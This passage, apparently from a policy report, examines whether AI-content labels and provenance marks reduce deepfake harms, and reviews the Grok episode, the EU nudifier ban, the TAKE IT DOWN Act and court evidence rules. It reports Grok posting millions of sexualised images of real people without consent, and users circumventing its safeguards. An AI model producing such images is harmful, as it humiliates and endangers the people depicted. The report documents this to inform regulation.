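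This case was also fictional, but there is some evidence about real politicians. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in which deepfakes reduced support for the candidates they targeted, even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake. Fact-checks did not fully restore that support.

Other results are more encouraging. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, showed 204 people videos of President Biden with labels stating whether his statements were real or deepfakes. Participants later correctly recalled the status of 94% of the deepfakes and 84% of the real videos. People can therefore remember a label, but Clark and Lewandowsky's participants knew that a video was fake and relied on it anyway. In *An Average Joe, a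 Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade deepfakes gave some of 443 participants false memories of political scandals and in some cases cut their stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%. In a follow-up with 300 people, the deepfakes had no measurable lasting effect on memories or beliefs after a debriefing. This shows that correction is possible, but a debriefing is much more thorough than a label, so a platform's notice might not achieve it.

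### Labels on written arguments

A label may do even less when the content is an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label did not reduce this effect.

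Of the people shown the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but it did not significantly change how far the message persuaded them, how accurate they judged it to be or how willing they were to share it. Support rose by 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points less to 2.0 points more). The label might therefore have a small effect, but it probably does not reduce the message's persuasive effect by as much as a fifth.

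The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues may understate the effect of an ordinary AI label, because it called the model an expert. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an experiment on a nationally representative sample of British adults, found that a label lowered the perceived accuracy of text but had limited broader effects. Readers can also reasonably ignore a label on an argument. Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in the messages, and a sound argument for paying athletes is just as sound if a machine wrote it. A picture of a flood, however, is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it. These results therefore apply more to mass-produced political messages than to deepfakes.

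### What labels do to everything else

When platforms label only some fakes, viewers may conclude that the rest are real. Researchers first found this with fact-checks and called it the implied truth effect. According to the review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

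Pawelczyk and colleagues found the same effect with AI labels. Participants who saw labels on some posts rated the unlabelled images as slightly more authentic, by roughly 0.05 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the direct effect. This is an improvement for real photographs but not for unlabelled fakes. If a share x of fakes is labelled, the average change in belief across all fakes is −0.27x + 0.05(1 − x), which is a reduction when x exceeds about one in six. If 26% of deepfakes on sensitive subjects carry a label in plain view, as the platform audits suggest, belief in fakes falls by only about 0.03 standard deviations on average. The spillover onto unlabelled images may be smaller when labels are rarer than in the experiment. Belief also falls only for the labelled fakes, so someone who deliberately uses a generator that doesn't mark its output gains a little credibility from everyone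 else's labels.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested a wider range of content on 1,354 Europeans and Americans. They showed participants true and false claims, each illustrated with either an AI-generated or a human-made image. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw only correct labels, and a third saw some incorrect ones. For false claims with AI images, participants answered correctly 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not.

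However, participants who saw the labels were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. They appeared to treat a label as a sign of falsehood and its absence as a sign of truth, and continued to do so when a third of the posts were labelled incorrectly. Overall, the groups with labels were worse at telling true claims from false ones, but the difference was tiny and only just statistically significant.

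That overall result depends on the mix of posts. A quarter of them paired a true claim with a realistic AI image, which is uncommon in news, so the experiment probably exaggerates that harm. The finding about false claims with human-made images is more worrying, because old or miscaptioned photographs are common. Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover for headlines, but these results still give some support to Becker's argument for removing visible labels from California's requirements on AI companies.

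### Real recordings dismissed as fake

As people learn that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can more plausibly dismiss it as fake. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* calls this the liar's dividend. In January 2021, for example, some supporters of Donald Trump suggested that a real video of him conceding the election was a deepfake.

In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, official-looking warnings falsely told some people that a real video was a deepfake. Among people who saw the real video of the official, 90% relied on it without a warning and 66% with one. For the influencer's video, the share fell only from 83% to 79%, and the difference in average ratings was not statistically significant. A false label can therefore make people less likely to rely on genuine evidence, but it does not reliably stop them from doing so. A denial by the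 person on the recording, who has an obvious motive to lie, may well carry less weight than a platform's warning.

General warnings about deepfakes may help liars too. The generic warning did not make participants more likely to think that the video was a deepfake, but it made them less sure of the official's guilt even when the video was real. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings. The warnings do not make people good at spotting fakes either. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which only 21.6% of participants picked out the deepfake from five videos.

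Liars can also exploit the marks on AI output. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic. Someone who wants to discredit a photograph of police violence could make a trivial edit with an AI tool, which would add a genuine AI mark, and then circulate the marked copy. Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show where the picture was edited and, when possible, a thumbnail of the original. A viewer could then see that the AI had changed a patch of sky and not the police officer.

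Signed provenance should reduce the liar's dividend, since a valid signature from a trusted camera helps the person who made a recording answer the charge that it is fake. But none of these experiments tested that. To test it, researchers would show people a genuine recording that its subject calls a deepfake, and compare belief in the recording with and without a verified signature. The closest evidence is a 2023 study of indicators like C2PA's, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, in which participants confused the credibility of the provenance information with that of the content. If viewers make that mistake, a signature could help a truthful witness, but it could also make a signed photograph with a false caption more credible.

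### What field data would add

The best field evidence so far concerns engagement, not belief. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) compared responses to TikTok posts before and after the platform made creators disclose AI-generated content, and ran eight further experiments. Disclosure reduced engagement, and Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* puts the fall in likes at 7% to 8%. Carney and colleagues found that people engaged less because they felt less connected to the creator, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. Lower opinions of the content did not explain the fall. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports a similar decline when researchers put AI labels on identical content, and a smaller one when the label said the content was AI-enhanced.

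The fall in likes on TikTok is weak evidence that labels slow the spread of deceptive deepfakes. People like a dance video partly because they like the dancer, but they may share a picture of a politician's arrest because of what it shows. These results therefore don't necessarily conflict with the finding that the label "AI-Generated" barely changes willingness to share a misleading image. Losing likes does give creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI, as Rijsbosch and colleagues point out, which could leave more synthetic media unlabelled.

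Field data could also show whether labels lose their effect once people have seen thousands of them. Most of the experiments measured belief within minutes, and many participants had rarely seen an AI label before. In the most informative study, a platform would hide its AI labels from a random sample of users, record what both groups shared, and ask some users from both a few days later what they believed. California may provide a rougher test in 2027. If platforms show provenance data only to users there, researchers can compare them with users in other states.

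### Replacing other measures against deception

For harms that depend on deception, the experiments and platform audits give a rough estimate of what labels achieve. If 26% of deepfakes carry a visible label and each label reduces the number of people fooled by about a sixth, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues found for images, labels prevent about 4% of the deception (0.26 × 0.16). For videos, if half of viewers notice the label and noticing it halves the video's influence, labels remove about 6.5% of the influence (0.26 × 0.5 × 0.5). Both figures ignore the extra credibility of unlabelled fakes. They are also averages that include careless and playful uploads, and the effect is close to zero for a deceiver who avoids marks.

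Better compliance would raise these numbers, but even if every deepfake video carried a label and every viewer noticed it, on these assumptions about half of the influence would remain. A rule that kept the video from reaching viewers would prevent all of it, as would a call-back that stopped a fraudulent payment. Labels therefore cannot replace stricter rules even against deception, the harm they suit best, and still less against fake nudes, which can do harm without deceiving anyone. They can reduce the influence of deepfakes that stricter rules leave online, either because moderators have not yet reached them or because the law protects them.

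## What protects people from sexual deepfakes?

Bans on tools, removal duties and criminal penalties can protect people from sexual deepfakes in ways that a label cannot. A fake nude can humiliate and frighten the person it shows even if every viewer knows it is fake. This happened on a huge scale around New Year 2026, when the chatbot Grok posted sexualised pictures of real people from an account that plainly belonged to an AI. Many of the stricter laws are so new that there is little evidence yet of how much abuse they prevent. When the EU's ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026, nine of the ten most popular sites were still online.

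### Why a label does little

Suppose a man uploads a colleague's holiday photograph to a nudification tool and sends the result to several people at work. Even if a label tells them that AI made the picture, they have still seen a realistic naked image of her that she never agreed to. She has to keep working with them, and she may fear what he will do next. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans such tools, describes this material as sexual violence and lists harms to dignity, autonomy, integrity and private life.

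A label showing that AI made a sexual picture can reduce some of the damage to the woman it depicts. Without the label, an employer might believe that she had posed for it, and a blackmailer might threaten to send it to relatives who would believe the same. Proof that the picture is fake would weaken the threat, but many people would still give in to keep even an obvious fake from their family.

Many fakes also circulate where no label will appear, such as in private messages or on a phone shown to friends, and the EU's duty to label deepfakes exempts private users. The maker of a fake nude already knows it is fake, so a label gives him no new information. *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, from the European Commission, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that removing such content afterwards or being transparent about it was "not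 nearly enough".

### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, which then also owned the social network X, gave its chatbot Grok a feature for editing pictures. Users could ask Grok's public X account to alter a photograph of a woman, for instance by putting her in a bikini, and the account would post the result publicly. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* points out that users could do this with ordinary photographs people had posted online, so almost anyone could become a target.

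Interest in Grok's image generation surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had generated. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. For this New York Times analysis, the reporters examined 525,000 of the images using two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

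The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, produced a higher estimate of three million. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and, with the help of AI, classified 65% as sexualised. It counted men and children as well as women, and included people in underwear or swimwear. It then applied the sample's percentages to a total of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 overall. Sampling error alone could put that figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

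Neither estimate counts victims or illegal images. Some people appeared in many pictures, and neither team could establish whether each person had consented, as Musk evidently had. The larger estimate also counts swimsuit pictures as sexualised, though they may break no law. Even so, the volume was very large. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023, as Conger and colleagues note.

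The episode is close to a natural test of what labels could achieve. Grok's own account posted the pictures, often directly below the request, so viewers had better evidence of AI origin than any small icon would give them. The women still objected. One wrote "Immediately delete this" about a picture of herself and added that she had not given permission, a complaint that better labelling would not have addressed.

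On 8 January, X first responded by limiting image generation on the platform to paying users, which significantly reduced the number of images. But Futurism points out that paying users could still undress people. The following week X said it would stop anyone from using Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing, a restriction that Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* dates to 14 January. Grok then largely refused to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The Engadget article also reports that the separate Grok app could still undress people.

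Regulators in several countries opened investigations. Ofcom, which enforces online safety law in Britain, could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). European authorities began investigations under data protection law and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. The European Commission had not yet decided the DSA case when she wrote on 3 December 2026.

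The problem continued after January. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), citing a Wired investigation, reported that dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American politician were still available on Grok's website in June. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, alleging that it had misled consumers about safety. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports the company's reply that users had deliberately circumvented its safeguards and that it had acted promptly to tighten them.

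### The EU ban on tools

Regulation 2026/1744 added two prohibitions to the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, for which consent is no defence. Both bans apply to supplying such systems in the EU and to using them for these purposes, whether or not the output is labelled.

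A system can fall under the ban in two ways. A nudification tool is banned because it is intended to make this material. A general-purpose image generator is banned if its design makes the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and its provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This second test matters for products like Grok, which were built for other purposes.

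The provider of a general-purpose generator therefore has to expect misuse and prevent it. It can remove sexual material from the training data, train the model to refuse requests, and use filters that block dangerous prompts or check images before the user sees them. It must also correct misuse it observes or hears about, including ways round its filters. Under the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A single clever workaround would not prove a breach, but a provider whose system undressed people whenever users asked in plain words would have little defence.

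The ban would still have missed much of what Grok posted. Its recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly naked people if no intimate parts are visible and nobody is engaged in sexually explicit activity. A fake picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini can humiliate her without meeting the definition. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) describes similar doubts, including a researcher's example of fake pictures of Muslim women without their hijabs. The definition is narrow because a ban on every sexualised picture would catch clothing adverts and much satire, and the regulation relies on its limits to justify interfering with free expression.

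Companies that violate the EU ban on AI nudification apps can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for missing labels is less than half as high, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and the AI Office is responsible for systems embedded in very large platforms, which should include Grok on X. But in June only eight member states had designated an authority, and Soares found that some of those still lacked legal powers. An official in Luxembourg told Soares that the official's office could not enforce the Act until the national parliament passed a law.

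*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports the first test of compliance, an audit by Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz. They found that nine of the ten biggest nudifier sites were accessible from at least two EU countries. They also uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. Eight of the ten sites removed clothing and six undressed her completely without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). The only safeguard was a box that users ticked to say they had consent. The regulation expects tools intended for intimate images to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent reliably, which a tick from the user cannot do.

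Most sites in the audit ignored the deadline, but a test on the first day cannot show what enforcement will achieve. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have closed. On the same day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how their services were preventing the spread of these tools. It also published draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

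Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another prohibition when it had not vigorously enforced the DSA against X. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a digital rights organisation that supported the ban, replies in effect that the DSA mainly addresses how platforms spread such content, not how people create it. The two laws therefore have different targets, but both depend on authorities willing to use them, because a company will not give up paying customers to comply with a ban it expects nobody to enforce.

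### Removal within 48 hours in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made "knowingly publishing" intimate images without consent a federal offence in the United States (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). The offence covers authentic images and "digital forgeries", and carries up to two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The offence also covers certain threats to publish, but not making a fake of an adult and keeping it private.

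A depiction counts as a digital forgery only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish it from an authentic one. A defendant might therefore argue that a large "AI" notice across the picture takes it outside the definition. The better reading is probably that the test concerns how realistic the depicted body and face are, since otherwise an abuser could escape punishment by adding a label. Legislators can avoid the problem by stating that a label is no defence.

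The Act also requires platforms to offer a process for reporting such images. Within 48 hours of a valid request, a platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026, with penalties of $53,088 per violation. The duty applies whether the image is real or fake (FTC, 2026), so moderators don't need a provenance mark or any other proof of how an image was made to know that they must remove it.

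Removal prevents more harm the sooner the victim finds the image. Suppose a picture gets half its eventual views on the first day, half of the remainder on the second, and so on. If the victim reports it at once and the platform takes the full 48 hours, removal prevents a quarter of the views. If she finds it after a week, removal two days later prevents only about 0.2%. Real pictures may circulate for longer, especially if they appear in searches for the victim's name, so late removal can prevent a larger share of views than this. But the victim still has to find the image first, and she may have to repeat the process on every site where it appears.

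The FTC has advised businesses to use hashing to stop copies of removed images from reappearing, according to the National Law Review. A strict hash misses altered copies, while a fingerprint may occasionally match the wrong picture. Neither helps against an abuser who uses the tool again to make a new fake.

Before enforcement began, the FTC wrote to major platforms to remind them of their duties. It also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, saying that they appeared to give victims no way to request the removal of images from their platforms. The FTC made clear that this was not a formal finding. It could object only about removal under the Act, which does not ban the supply of nudification tools. A company could therefore resolve the complaint by adding a reporting form and continue to generate fake nude images of people, although other laws might prevent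 this.

### Criminal offences in Britain and the EU

Britain has gone further in punishing creation. In January 2024 it became an offence in England and Wales to share an intimate image of someone without consent even if the image is fake. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult, or to request one, without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. The government brought that offence into force in February 2026, soon after the Grok episode. (Making sexual images of children was already illegal, whether or not a camera took them.)

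A law against creating sexual deepfakes covers a man who makes them of a colleague and shows nobody. But the police will seldom learn of him unless they find the pictures while investigating something else or a tool's provider reports him. The law may still deter people who assume that a fake is a harmless private joke, and it lets the police act before a picture spreads.

The British government also decided to target suppliers. Its Crime and Policing Bill proposed up to five years in prison for people who make, possess or supply AI tools optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. In January 2026 ministers promised to use the same bill against companies that supply tools designed to create non-consensual intimate images. A rule about what a tool is designed to do is simpler to apply than the EU's test of foreseeable misuse, but it suits general-purpose systems poorly. *Targeted and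 Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain has also enacted a 48-hour removal rule like the American one, whereas the EU still sets no fixed deadline.

The EU's directive on violence against women, adopted in 2024, requires member states to criminalise some sexual deepfakes. It must be a crime to produce or alter material so that a person appears to engage in sexually explicit activity, and then make it accessible to the public without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Threatening to do so in order to coerce someone must also be a crime. States have until 14 June 2027 to put the directive into national law. It does not require them to criminalise a fake that its maker keeps private or shows to one friend, but they may adopt broader offences.

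| Measure | What it targets | Does it cover a fake nobody has shared? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on tools | Supplying systems without adequate safeguards; using systems to make the banned material | Yes, by preventing its creation | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publishing images; platforms that fail to remove them | No, apart from certain threats | Offence in force since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 |
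| Offences in England and Wales | Creating, requesting or sharing images | Yes | In force |
| EU directive on violence against women | Making fakes public; threats to do so | No, apart from certain threats | States must implement it by 14 June 2027 |

These measures partly cover each other's gaps. The AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so it is uncertain how far its ban on *use* applies to an individual at home, but national criminal law can apply to that person. Prosecuting users one at a time would have been hopeless against millions of images in nine days, whereas a single filter in the tool could have blocked them all.

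### Wrongful removal and encrypted messages

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty because they expected false complaints. A platform risks a large penalty if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. Platforms therefore have a strong incentive to remove images first, and the 48-hour deadline leaves little time to check them. Someone could use the process against lawful pornography or a newsworthy photograph, and the Act does not require platforms to offer an appeal. American copyright law, by contrast, lets the person who posted an item contest its removal and penalises knowingly false complaints.

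Supporters can reply that a complaint must concern an intimate image of an identifiable person, so the process is hard to use against most political speech. Wrongly removing a lawful image for a few days is also usually less harmful than leaving a victim's image online, because the platform can restore the lawful image but can't undo people having seen the abusive one. This justifies quick removal, but not the lack of an appeal. Legislators could keep the deadline, add a right to contest the decision afterwards, and penalize knowingly false complaints.

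On an end-to-end encrypted service, only the sender and recipients can read a message, so the company cannot search for an abusive image or its copies. The FTC lists messaging services among those the Act can cover, and critics fear that this will push companies to weaken encryption or scan messages on people's phones. But the Act requires removal only after a request, and a recipient can report an image by sending the company a copy. The company can then act against the sender's account without reading everyone else's messages. It cannot reliably find or erase copies in other private chats, so removal will always be weak there. A safeguard in the generation tool can avoid this problem by preventing the image from being made.

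### Tools abroad and open-weight models

Many nudification sites operate from countries where European authorities have little power. Even if they all blocked European visitors, only a minority of their business would be affected. NewsIreland.EU cites an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which found that the nine remaining sites drew more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Some Europeans would also get round a block with software that disguises their location.

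Authorities can instead put pressure on the companies these sites depend on. Shultz and colleagues recommend duties for app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars, and want search engines to drop a site from their results once authorities have seized its domain. Mr. Deepfakes closed in 2025 after announcing that an essential service provider had withdrawn, which suggests that such pressure could work. Operators can look for new providers, but they lose money and visitors with each move.

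Their study also shows that much of the problem lies outside the large platforms. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 to sexual deepfakes, including about one in six of the women. But only eight of them, all women, had manipulated images live on the sites. The names, portraits or biographies of 22 members appeared on pages that linked to nudification tools. These pages don't host fakes themselves, so a duty to remove images may not cover them. Shultz and colleagues want the EU ban to cover these gateway pages too.

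Open-weight models are harder to control than websites. A user can download an image model, train it further on sexual pictures and run it at home, where no provider can refuse a request or report abuse. The EU ban covers generators that produce the forbidden material without significant technical modification, so a developer may escape responsibility for what users do after substantial retraining. Under the regulation, a developer's duty to correct misuse also partly depends on how it released the system, because it cannot recall copies from private computers.

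This limits what a ban can achieve but doesn't make it pointless. Open-weight models were available long before Grok's editing feature, and people could use them without X's permission. The number of deepfakes surged when millions of people could get a picture by typing a sentence. Dedicated sites are almost as convenient. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) describes how users can get their first few pictures free with just an email address. Many people who would use such a service will not learn to retrain a model. Some will, and others will move to a site that the authorities have not yet closed, so abuse will fall less than traffic to any one tool does.

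### Tracing the tool

Marks can still help investigators trace an image. If police recover a fake nude from a school group chat, a surviving signature or watermark may point to the company whose system generated it, and that company may have records linking the request to an account. The details that California requires in the hidden disclosure, especially the time and the unique identifier, could greatly narrow the search. The mark need not name the user, and naming users would reveal the identity of every honest user to anyone who found their pictures.

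How useful a mark is for this purpose depends on the records behind it. xAI already sends reports of AI-generated child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Harrison Dupré writes that, according to the center, more than 90% of them were useless because they lacked key information. The company that ran the tool sent these reports itself, so nobody needed a watermark to identify it. Investigators lacked information they could act on, which a marking duty does not supply.

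Marks could also help enforce the EU ban. If investigators keep finding abusive images with the mark of one general-purpose generator, they have evidence that such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome of its use, and that the provider's safeguards are failing. They would still have to rule out forged marks and check whether the system can produce the images. A missing mark would not show that an image came from elsewhere. A site operator who already ignores a ban that carries a €35 million fine is also unlikely to add a mark that would help the authorities find the site.

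## Do marks make takedown, liability and court cases work better?

Marks could help moderators decide what to review first, connect a deepfake to the company or person who made it, and settle disputes about whether a recording is genuine. If they do, a provenance mandate and stricter rules are complements. For images and video, however, these gains are still mostly predictions. The best evidence comes from telephone networks, where call signatures help regulators find the companies that carry illegal calls.

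### Finding content to remove

A platform that has to remove certain kinds of deepfakes must first find them. Users may report far more posts than moderators can check quickly. Software can read a mark much faster than a person can judge a video, so a platform could have moderators check posts with AI marks first. This helps only if harmful posts are more likely than harmless ones to carry a mark.

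Suppose users report 10,000 posts, 500 of which break the rules, and moderators have time to check 1,000. If they choose at random, they will find about 50 of the 500. If 30% of the harmful posts and 5% of the others carry an AI mark, checking the 625 marked posts first and filling the remaining time at random will find about 164. But if only 2% of the harmful posts carry a mark, because their makers avoid it, the same method will find about 37. That is worse than choosing at random, because moderators would spend almost half their time on harmless AI pictures. The platform audits cannot show which case is more realistic, because they measured labels on deepfakes in general, not on posts that broke a rule.

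A mark can also help after a moderator has made a decision about a picture. If the watermark contains a unique identifier, the platform can look for other copies and apply the decision to them too. Fingerprints already do much of this without a mark, so the mandate would partly duplicate existing tools.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives the largest platforms a reason to sort content in this way, because it requires them to assess and reduce the risks their services create. WITNESS points to that act, rather than the labelling rules, as the legal route for removing unlawful content. A mark does not show that a post is unlawful, so someone still has to decide whether the post is a fraud, a joke or a report about a fraud.

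Susser and colleagues warn against automatically blocking marked files without a human decision. They compare this to software that enforces copyright, which acts before anyone has considered the purpose of a use, whereas a court can consider it afterwards and find the use fair. WITNESS similarly wants removal systems to include due process, so that platforms don't take down satire, journalism or documentation of human rights abuses by mistake. Platforms can avoid most of this danger by using marks to decide which files people review first.

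Platforms already use marks to apply labels, and Instagram has said it will stop recommending realistic AI content that creators have not labelled. So platforms are willing to treat content differently because AI made it. It is reasonable to expect marks to make the removal of harmful deepfakes faster or more accurate, but these policies are not evidence that they do.

### Tracing an image to an account

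A mark may identify the company whose tool made an image, and sometimes the person who used it. The mark can contain an identifier that is meaningless to outsiders but that the company can link to an account through a log it keeps. Anyone who wants the user's name must persuade or compel the company to look it up. Alternatively, a personalised watermark gives each account its own pattern. Susser and colleagues consider this much more realistic for images and video than for text, which has too little room for a strong signal.

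California's law supports the first method because it requires a unique identifier but does not let the public use verification tools to identify users. Under the European Code, the details that would narrow a search are optional. In either place, an identifier can lead to a suspect only if the company has kept the log and the account can be traced to a real person.

Investigators should treat a watermark as a lead and not as proof, because it may be forged. Susser and colleagues explain that most current AI watermarking methods use the same secret key to add a watermark and to detect it. Anyone who gets hold of the detector itself, and not just access to a website that runs it, can therefore forge the watermark. With personalised watermarks, a forger might be able to frame another user. The company could check the accusation by looking in its log for a request that produced the image.

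Tracing also threatens people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Katz acknowledges that a provenance record can sometimes reveal who filmed a video, where and when. Journalists may struggle to prove that footage is authentic while protecting the dissident who supplied it. C2PA makes most of its statements optional, lets people redact sensitive fields, and allows certificates that do not name the signer. But if only one person could have made a recording, its place and time may be enough to identify them.

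AI tools create a similar risk for someone who makes a satirical video of an authoritarian leader. If the video carries an identifier, the government can demand the user's name from the company that made the tool. Susser and colleagues suggest that surveillance could become the main economic reason for adopting watermarks. A tracing system may also expose careless and innocent users more often than determined abusers, who can avoid marks.

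Signed telephone calls show that tracing can help enforcement, but calls pass through companies that a regulator can disconnect, and images don't have to. Tracing images by their marks is technically plausible, but its benefits are largely untested.

### Evidence in court

Fabricated evidence can have serious consequences before anyone tests it. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. The government later moved to dismiss the case and gave no reason on the docket. The fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the material, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught the fabrication.

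According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), the US Federal Rules of Evidence rest on an unstated premise that judges, jurors and lawyers can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. Under Rule 901, a party who offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the recording is what the party claims.

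A committee that proposes changes to these rules has drafted an additional test for suspected AI fakes. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the text of this draft, Rule 901(c). Suppose a shop sues a former cashier for theft and offers a phone video of her taking money from the till. Today, a manager can testify that the video shows what he saw, and the judge will normally let the jury watch it. Under the draft, a dispute about the video would have two steps:

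1. The cashier could not start an inquiry just by calling the video a deepfake. She would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated it, in whole or in part. She would normally also have to warn the shop before the trial.
2. If she succeeded, the shop would have to persuade the judge that the video was more likely than not authentic. The manager's testimony would not ordinarily be enough, because a witness may honestly mistake a convincing fake for the real event.

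Marks could help either side. An AI company's watermark in the file would give the cashier strong evidence for the first step, and an original file with a trusted signature from the phone's camera would give the shop strong evidence for the second. Neither is conclusive, because the manager may have used an AI tool only to brighten a real video, or someone may have used a signing camera to film a fake on a screen. Even if the judge admits the video, the cashier can dispute its authenticity before the jury.

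The committee has not approved the draft. In May 2026 it decided that no amendment was needed for now because courts had faced few disputes about deepfakes, but it kept working on the text in case it changed its mind. Brinsa reports that 931 federal judges answered a survey in January and only 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. According to Baker Botts, a law firm, a majority nevertheless favoured a rule. The number of challenges also leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. The committee took up the question again in October, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence.

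At the October meeting, an OpenAI lawyer who works on provenance told the committee that she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in future. If she is right, courts will depend more on a file's history. But she also said that companies' separate watermarking systems leave no universal way to verify content.

### What a missing record should count for

The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of facts that could help a challenger at the first step. According to Brinsa, the list includes missing or anomalous metadata, gaps in the chain of custody, and a party's failure to produce the original file when it offers a copy. Katz is more cautious, and would count a missing record against a party only when the facts of the case suggest one should exist. He compares this to the inferences courts already draw when a party fails to keep evidence it had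 a duty to preserve.

A calculation shows how strict that condition should be. Suppose the other evidence suggests a 10% chance that a video is fake, so the odds are one to nine. A missing signature raises the chance to 50% only if it is nine times as likely for a fake as for a genuine video. Even if every fake lacked a signature, no more than about 11% of genuine videos from the same source could lack one for the chance to reach 50%. An original file from a phone that signs by default might meet that condition, but a copy received through a messaging app almost certainly would not. The draft doesn't require judges to calculate probabilities, and a missing signature could still strengthen other evidence, but it should rarely be enough by itself.

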